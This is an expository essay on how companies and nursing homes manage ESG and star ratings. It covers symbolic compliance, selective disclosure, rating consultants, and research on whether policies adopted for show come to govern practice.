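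A statistical test by Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2023) offers some support for the interview findings. Signs of score management were stronger at companies with more ESG investors among their shareholders and at those earning more of their revenue from ESG-conscious customers.

Managers can also be wrong about the benefits. A company secretary who hears only that investors use ratings could easily overestimate how much a few extra points would help. Most of the investors interviewed for the British study said they used rating agencies mainly as a source of data and did not rely on the headline rating. One analyst remembered an agency giving the top grade to Boohoo, a fashion retailer, before the company ran into bad publicity. But some investors had clients who did look at the headline grade. One fund manager said a good grade helped because otherwise clients would ask how the fund could hold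 such a stock.

People sometimes misstate the reasons for their own decisions. A manager whose company ignored its rating because it was short of staff might prefer to say that the rating had no business value. The interviews can show that managers' beliefs about ratings matched their companies' responses, but they are weaker evidence of which came first.

*Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (Hauch, 2025) found a similar range among 13 listed German companies, from "Passive Receivers" to "Proactive Navigators". Companies with higher ESG performance managed their ratings more actively. Companies that perform well may take more interest in ratings, but if outsiders judge performance by ratings, active management may also make a company appear to perform well.

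### Complaining about a rating and using it

Slager and Gond's evidence comes from 63 interviews with 75 managers at 60 companies. The companies averaged about 75,000 employees, and 41 had headquarters in Europe. The researchers had not planned to ask about ratings in the second of their two rounds of interviews, but most managers complained about them anyway.

Grumbling was the most common of the four responses they identified. One manager said that if three or four CSR managers from large British companies met in a pub, they would end up ranting together about how much time ratings took and how little they got in return. Grumblers mostly complain to each other and keep filling in the forms, but this can change. One grumbler who had talked of refusing the most demanding raters worked for a company that later announced it would stop taking part in certain ratings.

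Contestation means taking the complaint to the rater. Some managers criticized the data or the method, such as a reliance on old newspaper stories. Others said the rater had put their company in the wrong category. A conglomerate, for example, may lose points because the rater compares it with companies in an industry that covers only part of its business. Several French managers objected to questions about diversity and governance that assumed British or American arrangements.

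A company that cherry-picks chooses which raters to answer, which questions to answer fully and which results to publicize. Some managers considered the FTSE4Good stock index easier to get into than the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, because FTSE4Good sets a fixed standard while the Dow Jones index admits only the top performers. Several companies reported only the dimensions on which they beat their peers.

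The researchers called the fourth response "microstatactivism", from "statistics" and "activism", meaning the use of a rating to win an argument inside the company. One company lost its place in a Dow Jones index when it came fourth in its sector instead of third. The board and the owners took it "incredibly personally", told the manager in charge to get the company back in, and offered whatever resources that required. Managers could use good scores too. One said that ratings were among the few ways to show board members that spending on social responsibility was worthwhile. Some managers also had a personal interest in a good rating because it was one of their performance targets.

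An internal champion can use such a moment to put a policy that exists only on paper into practice, but a bigger budget doesn't guarantee it. The manager recalled that the owners had offered the use of their names "to get the information". Better information might have been enough to gain one place in the index.

Managers often combined these responses. Slager and Gond called engagement cynical when a manager grumbled and cherry-picked, treating ratings as a nuisance while still trying to do well in them. They called it pragmatic when a manager contested ratings and also used them inside the company. A manager at a European energy company described the exercise as a "gigantic pain" and criticised several raters' methods, then said that the ratings were an extraordinary stimulus to the company's own policies. A manager can reasonably hold both views, because relying on a rating to win a budget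 is a good reason to want the rating to be right.

Each combination appeared in 45% of cases, but the two groups could overlap, since managers who showed one response tended to show the others. Pragmatic engagement was more common at companies with high CSR performance and at those whose raters disagreed about them. The link with disagreement makes sense, because a manager with one good score and one mediocre score can use the first to dispute the second. No company characteristic made the cynical combination significantly more likely.

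The sample included 12 companies that raters considered high performers, 48 they considered average, and no laggards. Laggards may have the most to gain from symbolic compliance, so the cynical share could be higher among companies as a whole. The researchers also usually spoke to only one person per company, often someone whose career depended on social responsibility mattering. A finance director at the same company might have described the ratings as paperwork for the CSR staff.

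### Publishing the harmless figures

Companies can also cherry-pick their own environmental figures. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones, which misleads even if every figure is correct. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied companies that appeared transparent by disclosing relatively benign environmental impacts while hiding how they really performed. Their data covered 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

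Detecting selective disclosure requires comparing the share of its impacts that a company reports with the share of the damage those impacts cause. Suppose Tarn has ten kinds of environmental impact and publishes figures on eight, including office paper and canteen water. It leaves out plastic waste and factory emissions, which do 80% of the harm. Tarn has disclosed 80% of the items but only 20% of the damage, and the difference of 60 percentage points is a reasonable measure of how selective it has been. If a competitor with the same impacts published only the two large ones, it would disclose 20% of the items and 80% of the damage. Tarn would still get the better score under a disclosure criterion that counted items.

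Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. These companies have more to hide, but more people are watching them. If an oil company leaves out its emissions, a campaign group will probably notice, and the omission may embarrass the company more than the figure would have.

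This finding concerns what companies publish, and a heavy polluter can report everything and go on polluting. The data are also nearly two decades old, and reporting rules have changed a good deal since. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a short account of the research, suggested that disclosure programmes could set different requirements for companies in different institutional environments. A rater could apply the same idea by looking harder at companies that attract little attention, such as a packaging maker with six plants and no campaigners protesting against it.

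### What a rating consultant sells

A company that lacks the staff for this work, or wants to do it better, can hire a consultant. Examples include ERM, a sustainability consultancy, and Morrow Sodali, which advises listed companies on corporate governance and shareholder relations. Some rating agencies and data providers also sell services to companies. Interviewees in the British study mentioned comparisons with competitors, training for boards and managers, and advice on green bonds, which companies issue to borrow money for environmental projects.

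Suppose Tarn hires a consultant to raise its score. The work might begin with a gap analysis, a table that sets the rater's criteria beside Tarn's current marks. If a criterion has weight *w* and Tarn can raise its raw score on it from *s* to *s′*, the rating goes up by

gain = w(s′ − s)

and a client with a limited budget will want to know the gain for each euro spent. Take the weights from the anonymized company in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's data, and some invented costs. A whistleblower policy that costs €2,000 to write takes Tarn from 0 to 100 on a criterion with a weight of 2%, a gain of 2 points. New machinery costing €3 million might take it from 40 to 60 on carbon intensity, which has a weight of 0.5%, a gain of 0.1 points. Each euro spent on the policy then buys 30,000 times as many points as a euro spent on the machinery.

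A working whistleblower channel might cost €60,000 a year, €58,000 more than a written policy. If the criterion is only whether a policy exists, the extra spending earns no points. A consultant can recommend the document first without being cynical, because the client asked how to raise its score and this is the correct answer. A conscientious consultant would add that the machinery may cut Tarn's energy bills and that a hotline that doesn't work could lead to a lawsuit, but neither point appears in a table of criteria.

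The consultant can also supply the missing policy, perhaps adapted from one written for an earlier client. A good template could spread between companies this way, as Edelman describes compliance structures spreading among employers.

Consultants may also draft questionnaire answers, or check that the client's draft contains the terms a rater looks for. Another product is a comparison with the client's peers. This can be persuasive in a boardroom, since directors who don't know what a good score is can see that a competitor has a better one. When ERM asked companies how they used ESG ratings to prepare for new regulations, 73% said they used them to compare themselves with others.

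In its survey report, the consultancy ERM recommends that companies concentrate on the raters that matter most to their stakeholders, take part in data reviews, and use ratings to identify gaps in performance. This gives some idea of what a consultancy tells clients. A company that followed all of the advice might run its plants better, but it could also follow most of it without changing anything outside its sustainability department.

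A rater that also sells advice to the companies it rates has a reason not to offend them. Many interviewees in the British study complained about conflicts of interest at proxy advisors, firms that advise shareholders how to vote. They mostly mentioned ISS, which sells services to companies, and Glass Lewis, which requires companies to subscribe before they can see its research reports on them. A European Union law now requires ESG raters to separate their business activities to prevent conflicts of interest. Most of its obligations apply only from 2026, so it is early to judge whether the separation works.

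### The case for hiring help

Consultants can do useful work. Raters' methods are complicated and they change, and many companies can't afford a specialist. In the British study, a company secretary at a firm with its own reporting teams expressed complete sympathy for smaller companies without them. An investor's head of ESG said smaller companies struggled because they didn't know the buzzwords. If so, ratings partly measure the size of a company's reporting department, and a consultant who explains the buzzwords to a well-run small company makes its rating more accurate.

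Consultants can also cut duplicated work. Raters ask for similar facts in different forms, and a reporting manager at a utility told ERM that the requests often arrived at the same time, or just as the company was preparing its annual report. A consultant could build one set of figures and adapt it for each rater, which would free time for more useful work. Slager and Gond describe a North American retailer that found ratings a distraction and decided to answer only those it considered professional, so that it could put more effort into its social responsibility programmes. Turning raters down costs less than hiring a consultant, but a company can't turn down a rating that its largest customer insists on.

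ERM and Morrow Sodali produced much of this evidence, so their own interests matter. ERM recruited its 386 respondents through its own email lists and professional networks, so some may have been clients, and companies that care about ratings were probably more likely to answer. 84% said that they would continue to respond to ratings and considered them important to their sustainability strategy, a finding that suits a firm that advises on sustainability. But ERM also reported a finding that suits it less, that 46% expected ratings to become less relevant. It urged raters to publicize the "proven financial advantages" of a high rating. If Clementino and Perkins are right that companies act on their beliefs about material benefit, a consultancy gains from persuading companies that these advantages exist, whether or not they do.

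Morrow Sodali's clients include the kind of company that complains about raters, and the British study records many such complaints. But the study also had an academic partner in Durham, whose lead researcher described the findings in Tilba (2024), *The influence of proxy advisors and ESG rating agencies*, as challenging the idea that ratings have a clear-cut and direct impact. The opposite conclusion would have been more useful to a firm that wanted to frighten companies into buying help with their ratings.

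It is hard to tell from a client's score alone whether a consultant changed anything except the score. Companies don't hire consultants at random. A company might hire one in the same month that it appoints its first head of sustainability and orders new machinery, which would make the effects of the three hard to separate. A fair test would compare clients with similar companies that hired no consultant, examine each criterion separately, and check whether measures such as a whistleblower line work in practice. If a client's marks for policies and disclosure jumped in the first year while its emissions and staff turnover stayed level for the next four, the consultant had probably improved only the paperwork.

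## Do higher scores reflect changed conduct?

Researchers can't tell from a company's score alone whether its conduct has changed, because the company supplied much of the information behind the score. To detect symbolic compliance, they need a second measure based on information that the company didn't prepare, or at least didn't prepare for the rater. If Tarn's environmental score rises by ten points, they can check government records of its emissions, complaints from its neighbours and news reports of spills.

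All such measures have flaws. Journalists may never write about a packaging company with six plants. A whistleblower line that works brings misconduct to light, so Tarn could look worse in the news in the year it became more honest. An outcome can also improve without anyone doing a better job. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey (2019), in *Under pressure*, cite medical facilities that improved their mortality ratings by admitting healthier patients. Government figures often come from the companies themselves. American factories, for example, report their own toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although a false report to the EPA is riskier than an optimistic answer to a rating agency.

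### When Sustainalytics changed its weights

Cornaggia and Cornaggia examined how a company's score on a criterion changes when a rater gives that criterion more weight. Over the ten years they covered, Sustainalytics updated its ratings every month and often changed the weights. They followed 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated throughout the period, excluding banks, insurers and utilities. They had nearly 1.8 million observations, each one company's raw score on one criterion in one month.

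When the weight on a criterion rose, the raw score tended to rise in the same month, by an average of 0.90 points out of 100 for each additional percentage point of weight. The researchers describe this as about 14% of a typical change, by which they mean the standard deviation of the monthly changes, 6.56 points. In most months a score doesn't change at all, but when it does it can jump by 25 points or more. The 0.90 is an average over many scores that didn't change and a few that jumped.

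Scores did not fall when weights fell, but this could happen whether companies had changed their conduct or only their paperwork. A company wouldn't withdraw a policy because it earns fewer points, and a company that had really improved would probably not undo the improvement either.

The link between increases in a criterion's weight and increases in companies' scores on it is loose, and appears only in averages over hundreds of companies. Between September and October 2011, Sustainalytics raised the weights on 19 of the 64 criteria for the researchers' anonymized company. The company already had full marks on five of those. Of the other 14, its score rose on two, both environmental programmes. The weight of the whistleblower criterion rose from 1.5% to 2%, but the company's score on it stayed at 50. Its score also rose on three criteria that had gained no weight, including one on sustainable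 fisheries, where the score doubled as the weight halved.

Scores and weights might also rise together by coincidence. To guard against this, the researchers estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

score = β × weight + (company × criterion) + (company × month) + (criterion × month) + error

where β is the 0.90. The terms in brackets are called fixed effects, and each removes one kind of coincidence. The company-criterion term compares Tarn only with itself on the same criterion, so it doesn't matter if Tarn has always been good at saving water. The company-month term removes anything that lifted all of Tarn's scores at once, such as a new head of sustainability. The criterion-month term removes anything that lifted every company's score on one criterion, such as a public campaign for more diverse boards. After all this, the estimate depends on cases in which a criterion gained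 more weight for Tarn than for other companies, and Tarn's score on it rose by more than theirs did.

The link was strongest for preparedness criteria, which fits the idea that companies were writing policies to meet the criteria. It was positive in ten of the 11 calendar years, though statistically significant in only five. The estimate for governance criteria was too imprecise to be useful. This is a slight problem for the paperwork explanation, because the governance criteria include policies on bribery and money laundering, which are quick to write.

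### Incidents and toxic releases

Cornaggia and Cornaggia used RepRisk, a service that collects news of companies' involvement in harmful incidents, to test whether companies had also changed their conduct. They split each raw score into a part that the weight predicted and a remainder. If companies had responded to the weights by behaving better, those with a higher predicted part should have had fewer incidents over the next 12 months. The researchers found no such relationship for environmental, social or governance incidents, even when they counted severe, novel or widely reported ones more heavily.

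They repeated the test for environmental criteria, using EPA figures on the toxic chemicals that companies release, recycle, treat or transfer, up to two years ahead. The weight-driven part was statistically significant at the 10% level in three of the 42 regressions, and chance alone would produce about four such results. The largest of the three effects was a reduction of about 0.005 standard deviations in chemical transfers.

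This is weaker evidence against the companies than it may seem. Because the researchers predicted scores from weights alone, the weight-driven part of a score is just the weight on a different scale, so they in effect tested whether companies had fewer incidents after a criterion gained weight. The average criterion carried 1.59% of the total, so a gain of 0.90 points on it adds about 0.01 points to a rating out of 100. Even an entirely genuine gain of that size would hardly show in a count of news stories. The test can rule out a large improvement in conduct, but there was little reason to expect one.

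The remainder of the scores didn't predict fewer incidents either, which is more worrying for anyone who buys the rating because the remainder covers every other reason for a score to change, including real improvement. Higher scores went with slightly more incidents that spanned more than one of the three areas.

### Who moved the score?

A month is too short for most companies to change what they do, so something else must explain most of the link. Sustainalytics may have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed that criterion's weight. Scores did become more volatile when weights went up. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that a new scoring method should lower scores about as often as it raises them, but they found only rises. Their fixed effects would also remove any change in scoring that applied equally to all companies.

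One version of this explanation has not been ruled out. Scores drifted upward over the decade. If analysts re-examine a criterion mainly when it gains weight for a particular group of companies, they would discover all at once the improvements those companies had made over the previous year or two. The companies' scores would then jump in the month of the weight change, even though no company had reacted to it. This would also explain the asymmetry, because analysts would have less reason to re-examine a criterion that was losing weight.

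Sustainalytics, the rater, does not appear to have added or dropped criteria to please the companies. A rater trying to do so would be expected to drop criteria on which they did badly, but the ones it dropped had an average score of 61.5 in their last month, and the ones it introduced started at 47.6. This evidence is weaker for changes to the weights of existing criteria. Scores were already more likely than usual to rise in the month before a weight increase. Companies may have had some warning, or Sustainalytics may have moved weight towards criteria on which they were improving.

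The researchers' explanation is that companies influenced the rater. Simon MacMahon, head of research at Sustainalytics, wrote that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view" when the agency sends them its drafts. This fits managers' accounts of disputing their scores. A draft with new weights would also show a company where to concentrate, which could explain the timing. But the researchers didn't see the companies' comments on the drafts, so they couldn't check whether companies sent in new policies in the months when scores jumped.

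The equation also included the weights in the month before and the month after, with coefficients of −0.38 and −0.44. Together with the 0.90, they add up to 0.08, and versions with more months on either side give similar totals. Taken literally, this means that a lasting increase in weight would raise the score briefly and then leave it about where it started. If companies were responding by writing new policies, the increase should last, because a new policy should keep earning its points. But the estimates for the neighbouring months are imprecise, because weights hardly change from one month to the next, so they are only weak evidence against that explanation.

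The best single explanation is probably that companies manage their ratings, but the evidence is circumstantial. The study circulated in 2023 and is still listed as a working paper, with a version dated 2026 (Cornaggia, 2026, *Jess Cornaggia CV*).

*The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) also finds limited real change after a rater upgrades or downgrades a company. Companies adjusted their practices only in governance, and the rating changes had no significant effect on capital expenditure. This may be because governance changes cost little. A board can appoint an independent director at its next meeting, whereas installing a cleaner furnace requires capital spending.

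A score can also move, or fail to move, because of the rater. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that companies got higher ratings when they shared large owners with the rating agency, and that those with inflated ratings at the start performed worse later. Bloomberg Businessweek reviewed 155 upgrades by MSCI and concluded that as many as half of the companies had done nothing and were upgraded because of changes in method. In July, MIT Sloan (2026) announced a working paper, co-written by Jess Cornaggia, which found that the largest ESG rater had held ratings steady when the underlying data justified a change. MSCI had already rejected the paper's claims, saying that the researchers could not accurately reconstruct its scores. If the paper is right, some companies improved and got no credit for it. This is the opposite of symbolic compliance, but in both cases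 outsiders cannot learn from the rating whether a company's conduct has changed.

### How much of a score is a promise

Scores can rise without better conduct partly because they reward promises. *Uncovering ESG Ratings* (Ferro, Marazzina and Stocco, 2025) estimates how much LSEG's scores reward them. LSEG doesn't fully disclose how it combines its data, so the researchers trained machine-learning models to predict the scores from the underlying metrics and identify which metrics mattered most. They used data covering 2010 to 2023, downloaded in September 2023. They then estimated the weight LSEG gives each theme in each industry, and sorted the metrics into forward-looking promises and backward-looking results.

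On average, about 60% of a score was based on promises and about 40% on results. Cornaggia and Cornaggia classed 60% of observations as performance, but the figures are hard to compare because their study counted observations without weighting them and defined performance broadly. Ferro and colleagues also cite Guerrero and Viteri, who found that outcome and impact indicators contributed only 18% to 37% of the total.

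A company that sincerely intends to halve its emissions has to set the target before it can meet it. The 60% is therefore the share of a score that a company can earn without results, and the share that companies did earn with empty promises may be much smaller. However, *Tilting the wrong firms* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022), which introduced the sorting method, found that high ratings were associated with worse environmental and social performance because companies had not fulfilled their promises.

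The estimate leaves out LSEG's separate adjustment for controversies, so it understates the role of conduct in any score that includes the adjustment. A 2012 score in the 2023 download may also differ from the one investors saw in 2012, because LSEG rewrites old scores. LSEG has since expanded its data from about 630 metrics to more than 870, so the share of the score that reflects conduct may have changed.

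If a company doesn't say whether it has a policy, LSEG records the worst answer. This pushes companies to publish, as the rule intends, but it also means that Tarn's two-page document would raise Tarn above the lowest mark. The benefit would shrink as other companies published similar documents, because LSEG's scores are percentile ranks, which compare companies with one another.

### Stars that nursing homes gave themselves

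The star ratings of American nursing homes offer a cleaner test, because for years a single rating combined government inspectors' findings with figures that the homes reported about themselves. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gives each home between one and five stars. According to *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016), Medicare started with the stars from an annual on-site inspection, then adjusted them using two areas that the homes reported themselves, staffing and quality measures. It added a star for each area in which the home had five stars and removed a star for each area in which it had only one. A home that inspectors rated as average, with three stars, could therefore reach five through its own figures.

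Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, and the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. Inspection stars didn't change, but Medicare grades inspections on a curve within each state, so the average inspection rating would stay flat even if every home improved.

Nursing homes had a financial reason to want more stars. In California, the average three-star home made a profit of $10.44 per patient per day, and the average five-star home made $16.88. Han and colleagues examined 1,219 Californian homes and found that those with more to gain were more likely to add stars through self-reporting. If the added stars reflected better care, inspectors should have noticed. But the correlation between self-reported and inspection stars in the same year was only around 0.2, and self-reported stars did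 not predict the next year's inspection.

A low correlation may only mean that inspectors look at different things, so the researchers turned to complaints that patients had made to the state. Homes with the same inspection stars had similar complaint records, even when self-reported figures had raised the overall rating of some, while records differed among homes with the same overall rating but different inspection stars. A family choosing a home could therefore have ignored the stars added by self-reported figures. The comparison favours the inspectors somewhat, because the state's data included complaints that Medicare had already counted in its ratings.

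*Winning at All Costs* (2018), the published version, identified just 6% to 8.5% of a group of suspect homes as likely inflators. However, the original report flagged a home only at 95% confidence, so a home that exaggerated modestly would probably have gone undetected.

Ody-Brasier and Sharkey studied how nursing homes responded when Medicare raised the number of nursing hours required for a given number of stars. Homes that were about to lose a star, although nothing about them had changed, tended to report more staff afterwards. More nursing should mean fewer bedsores, since patients who can't move get them when nobody turns them often enough. The researchers found no improvement in bedsores to match the reported increase in staff.

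They found little support for two innocent explanations, that the homes had hired too few people to make a difference or had hired them ineffectively. False reporting therefore remained a strong possibility, though they had no direct proof of it. Nursing homes also underreport bedsores, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because a home that had begun to falsify both figures would have reported fewer bedsores.

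### When Medicare asked for payroll records

Medicare later obtained better staffing data from payroll records, which it began collecting in 2016 and has used in the star ratings since April 2018 (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019). KFF Health News reported that among more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%. A study of 15,399 homes by researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt, described in the trade publication McKnight's (*Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*), also found that 70% had reported more direct-care staff under the old system than their payrolls showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes.

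The industry objected to the comparison, which one of its representatives likened to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. David Grabowski, a Harvard professor who worked on the study, replied that the comparison was worthwhile because Medicare was using the new data for the same purpose as the old. That is a fair reason to show the public the two figures side by side, but it isn't evidence that the homes had lied.

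Some nursing homes with inflated staffing ratings had probably reported their staffing truthfully. Under the old system, a home reported its staffing around the time of its annual inspection, so a manager who expected the inspectors could bring in extra nurses and report them accurately. Payroll records cover every day of the year, including days when inspectors are unlikely to visit. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, tracked about 15,650 homes and found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays. For registered nurses, the most highly trained nursing staff, it was 38% lower. The old ratings therefore overstated staffing at most homes, partly through false figures and partly through accurate figures for unusual days, and the payroll comparison can't separate the two.

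HealthDay's *Updated staffing data lowers ratings for many nursing homes* (2018) reports that homes received one star for staffing if they had no registered nurse on "a high number of days" over three months, supplied payroll data that Medicare couldn't verify, or supplied no payroll data.

The homes still submit the payroll records themselves, and Medicare doesn't use them to enforce the legal minimum of nursing hours, according to *Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general. But an auditor can check a payroll, and a home that reports a nonexistent nurse now has to falsify her wages too. The new figures also agree better with other evidence of quality. Williams and colleagues found more staff at homes with better inspection ratings.

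While nursing homes measured their own nursing hours and nobody checked the figures, a staffing rating was about as easy to satisfy on paper as a criterion that requires a policy. This was so even though the rating looks like a performance criterion, because nursing hours are a measured quantity.

### What an environmental certificate is worth

A rater can also give credit for a certificate from an outside auditor. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, the procedures an organization uses to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and check progress. It doesn't prescribe any level of emissions. Sustainalytics had a criterion for external certification of such systems. Cornaggia and Cornaggia classed that criterion as performance, so it matters whether certified plants pollute less.

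Studies of ISO 14001 have reached different conclusions. Olivier Boiral, in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), studied nine certified organizations in Canada and found that their daily practice was largely decoupled from the documented system. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, after allowing for past emissions and legal compliance records.

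Both findings can be right. An average improvement across thousands of facilities could include many where the certificate changed nothing, and nine case studies can't show how common those are. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), found that facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly. The standard dates only from 1996, so the certified facilities in the American comparison had adopted it early. They may also have been more likely to put it into practice, as were early adopters of the executive pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied.

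### When a bad grade led to lower emissions

Some of the best evidence that ratings can change conduct comes from Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). When KLD, which rated companies for socially responsible investors, expanded its coverage, many companies received their first environmental rating, whether they wanted one or not. Those rated poorly went on to cut their toxic emissions more than those with better ratings or none. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey cite the study as an example of organizations that responded to ratings with real improvements.

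The effect was stronger where a company had cheap ways to improve and where it could expect to gain more from improving, as in heavily regulated industries. This agrees with what Clementino and Perkins heard from managers in Italy, who acted on ratings when they thought doing so would benefit the company.

Chatterji and Toffel found an effect and Cornaggia and Cornaggia found almost none, but both pairs used the EPA's toxic release figures, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference. The events they studied differed greatly in size. A first public rating that puts a company among the worst polluters may well reach the board. A change of half a percentage point in the weight of one criterion, in a rating the company has had for years, will probably reach only the person who fills in the forms, who can write a policy but can't order new machinery.

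Cost would also have affected how Tarn responded to a poor first rating from KLD. If most of its emissions had come from a leaking solvent tank, its managers would probably have replaced the tank for €20,000. But if the only remedy had been the €3 million of new machinery, they might well have started by asking the lawyer for an environmental policy.

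## Can a policy adopted for show become real?

If Tarn's lawyer writes that environmental policy, it will probably stay on the company's website for years, and in that time people at the plants might begin to follow it. Sociologists use the term recoupling for what happens when a policy that existed on paper comes to govern practice. Some researchers think an empty policy makes real change less likely, because it satisfies people who would otherwise demand more. If so, a rater who gives points for documents does some harm. Others think an empty policy makes change more likely, because a company that has made a public promise finds it harder to refuse later. In that case, the rater is giving credit early for a change that may follow.

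### A compliance programme that the sales force could ignore

MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices were widespread. The firm had a compliance programme of rules, training and officers to keep staff within the law, but had decoupled it from its core business. MacLean and Behnam argue that the programme created a "legitimacy facade", behind which misconduct could become normal. The firm eventually lost its good standing with outsiders as well.

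On this account, an empty programme can be worse than none. If a firm has no compliance officers, a regulator at least knows that nobody inside is checking. Westphal and Zajac's work on executive pay is consistent with this, since incentive plans that companies never used still headed off other reforms.

An empty policy may also affect the people who work under it. In *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, MacLean, Litzky and Holderness surveyed 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where companies had decoupled their formal ethics programmes, employees had less respect for the programme and were more likely to feel that their employer had broken an unwritten bargain. They were also more cynical about the organization, and unethical behaviour was more common.

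This kind of cynicism could make a later, sincere attempt fail. Suppose a machine operator at Tarn calls the number in the whistleblower policy and nobody answers. Three years later the company hires a competent hotline firm and puts up new posters. She has no reason to think this number is any different, and she will probably tell her colleagues about the last one.

The evidence has limits. MacLean and Behnam examined only one firm, where things had gone badly wrong, and a firm whose empty programme did no damage would probably not have attracted a study of misconduct. In the survey, some employees may have been cynical before they saw a gap between the ethics programme and daily life, since employees who already distrust management tend to see such a gap whether or not it is unusually large.

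### Promises that other people can quote

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen put the optimistic case in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). Aspirational talk is their term for statements of ideals that a company has not yet lived up to. They argue that the difference between such talk and the company's conduct can stimulate improvement, whereas most writers on corporate responsibility treat it as a fault to eliminate. They regard talking as a kind of action, because an announcement changes what people expect of the company and gives its employees something to cite. If companies could only mention what they had already achieved, they would promise very little that anyone could hold them to.

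The article is theoretical, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how common it is. The effect also depends on somebody taking the words seriously. The compliance programme at the financial firm MacLean and Behnam studied contained plenty of suitable language, but this evidently didn't restrain the people selling the firm's products.

*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* examines a case where outsiders did take the words seriously. The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard under which banks agree to assess the environmental and social risks of large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. Haack and colleagues studied the narratives that banks and their observers built up around the standard. A bank might begin by talking about responsible lending because its competitors did. Campaigners could then quote the commitment whenever the bank financed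 something destructive, and the bank could hardly reply that it had never meant it. In this "moral entrapment," the bank concedes a little each time, and the concessions add up to a commitment it never decided to make.

Stories are somewhat unreliable evidence that a policy adopted for show can become real, because a bank has good reason to prefer a story in which it started badly and then improved. Campaigners are less likely to flatter the banks, but they may overestimate their own influence.

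### Letting companies pretend for a while

If companies that adopt a policy for show can come to follow it, a standard-setting body might do better by tolerating some pretence. Haack and Schoeneborn, in *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, describe the prevailing view that transparency forces companies to stop decoupling and "walk the talk". They used a formal model to explore whether opacity might help instead. A company that fears exposure may refuse to sign up to a standard, and then it never hires the people or meets the critics who might have changed it.

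Haack and Schoeneborn developed the idea with Dirk Martignoni in *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility*. They asked when transparency helps or hinders substantive adoption, and suggested that it may be best to begin with opacity and introduce transparency later. In their model, lax checking is the bait that attracts companies with little intention of doing anything. The switch to strict checking after they have signed makes it embarrassing for them to keep doing nothing.

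A much simplified version with invented numbers shows what the argument needs. Suppose that 100 companies could sign a standard, and that 20 of them would carry it out in any case. With strict checks from the first day, those 20 sign and the other 80 stay away. With no checks, another 50 sign for show. Each year, a tenth of the companies that are still pretending begin to do what they promised. Checks begin after five years, when half of the remaining pretenders comply and half withdraw. The number of companies carrying out the standard is then

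20 + 50(1 − 0.9⁵) + ½ × 50 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 20 + 20.5 + 14.8 ≈ 55

which is far better than 20. But if no pretender ever improves on its own, and all of them withdraw when the checks begin, the total is 20 again, and 50 companies have enjoyed five years of credit they didn't earn. So the result depends on how many pretenders drift into compliance and how many would rather comply than leave. Both would be difficult to measure, because companies don't announce that they are pretending.

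The plan also assumes that the switch happens. Fifty companies that signed for show would oppose strict checks, and by the fifth year some of them might sit on the committee that decides.

### How a paper policy takes hold

A policy adopted for show can become real when the people hired to maintain it believe in it. András Tilcsik described a case of this in *From Ritual to Reality*, a 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal system for allocating its budget, but senior officials disagreed with the thinking behind it and kept dividing the money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, they hired younger staff trained in the system's methods, and these newcomers believed in the methods. As the newcomers grew in number and influence, the agency began to use the official system, and the senior officials lost the discretion that the hiring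 was meant to protect. The agency's practice now matched what it had told outsiders, though this doesn't settle whether it spent the money better.

An official who doesn't believe in the policy may still come to depend on it. Suppose Tarn appoints a compliance officer only because a rater asks for one. If nobody ever calls her, someone will eventually question whether her job is needed, so she has reason to visit the plants and explain the hotline. She may also cite a poor score when she asks for a budget.

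Publishing figures can have a similar effect. If Tarn reports this year that its hotline took 12 calls, somebody will have to count the calls next year too. Leaving the figure out would be noticeable, and reporting zero would raise questions. Tarn may still not investigate the calls, but it is less likely to forget the hotline if it has to report the number of calls every March.

Recoupling can also be painful. In *The Myth Incarnate*, also from 2010, Tim Hallett described an American city elementary school where accountability had long been official policy while teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal began to monitor and standardize teaching to make practice match the policy. Teachers no longer knew what to expect or what counted as doing the job well, a reaction Hallett called "epistemic distress", and the school fell into open conflict. The principal gained the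 oversight the policy called for, but teachers lost routines that had made the school workable for them.

Other principals have tried to avoid such conflict. Duncan describes principals who had to carry out state-required teacher evaluations and let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" to reduce the stress. Teachers gave the kind of lesson the district wanted on the day of the evaluation, but their everyday lessons were different. An evaluator who came only on that day could easily conclude that the policy had become everyday practice, much as an inspector might misjudge the usual staffing at a nursing home that brought in extra nurses around the time of its inspection.

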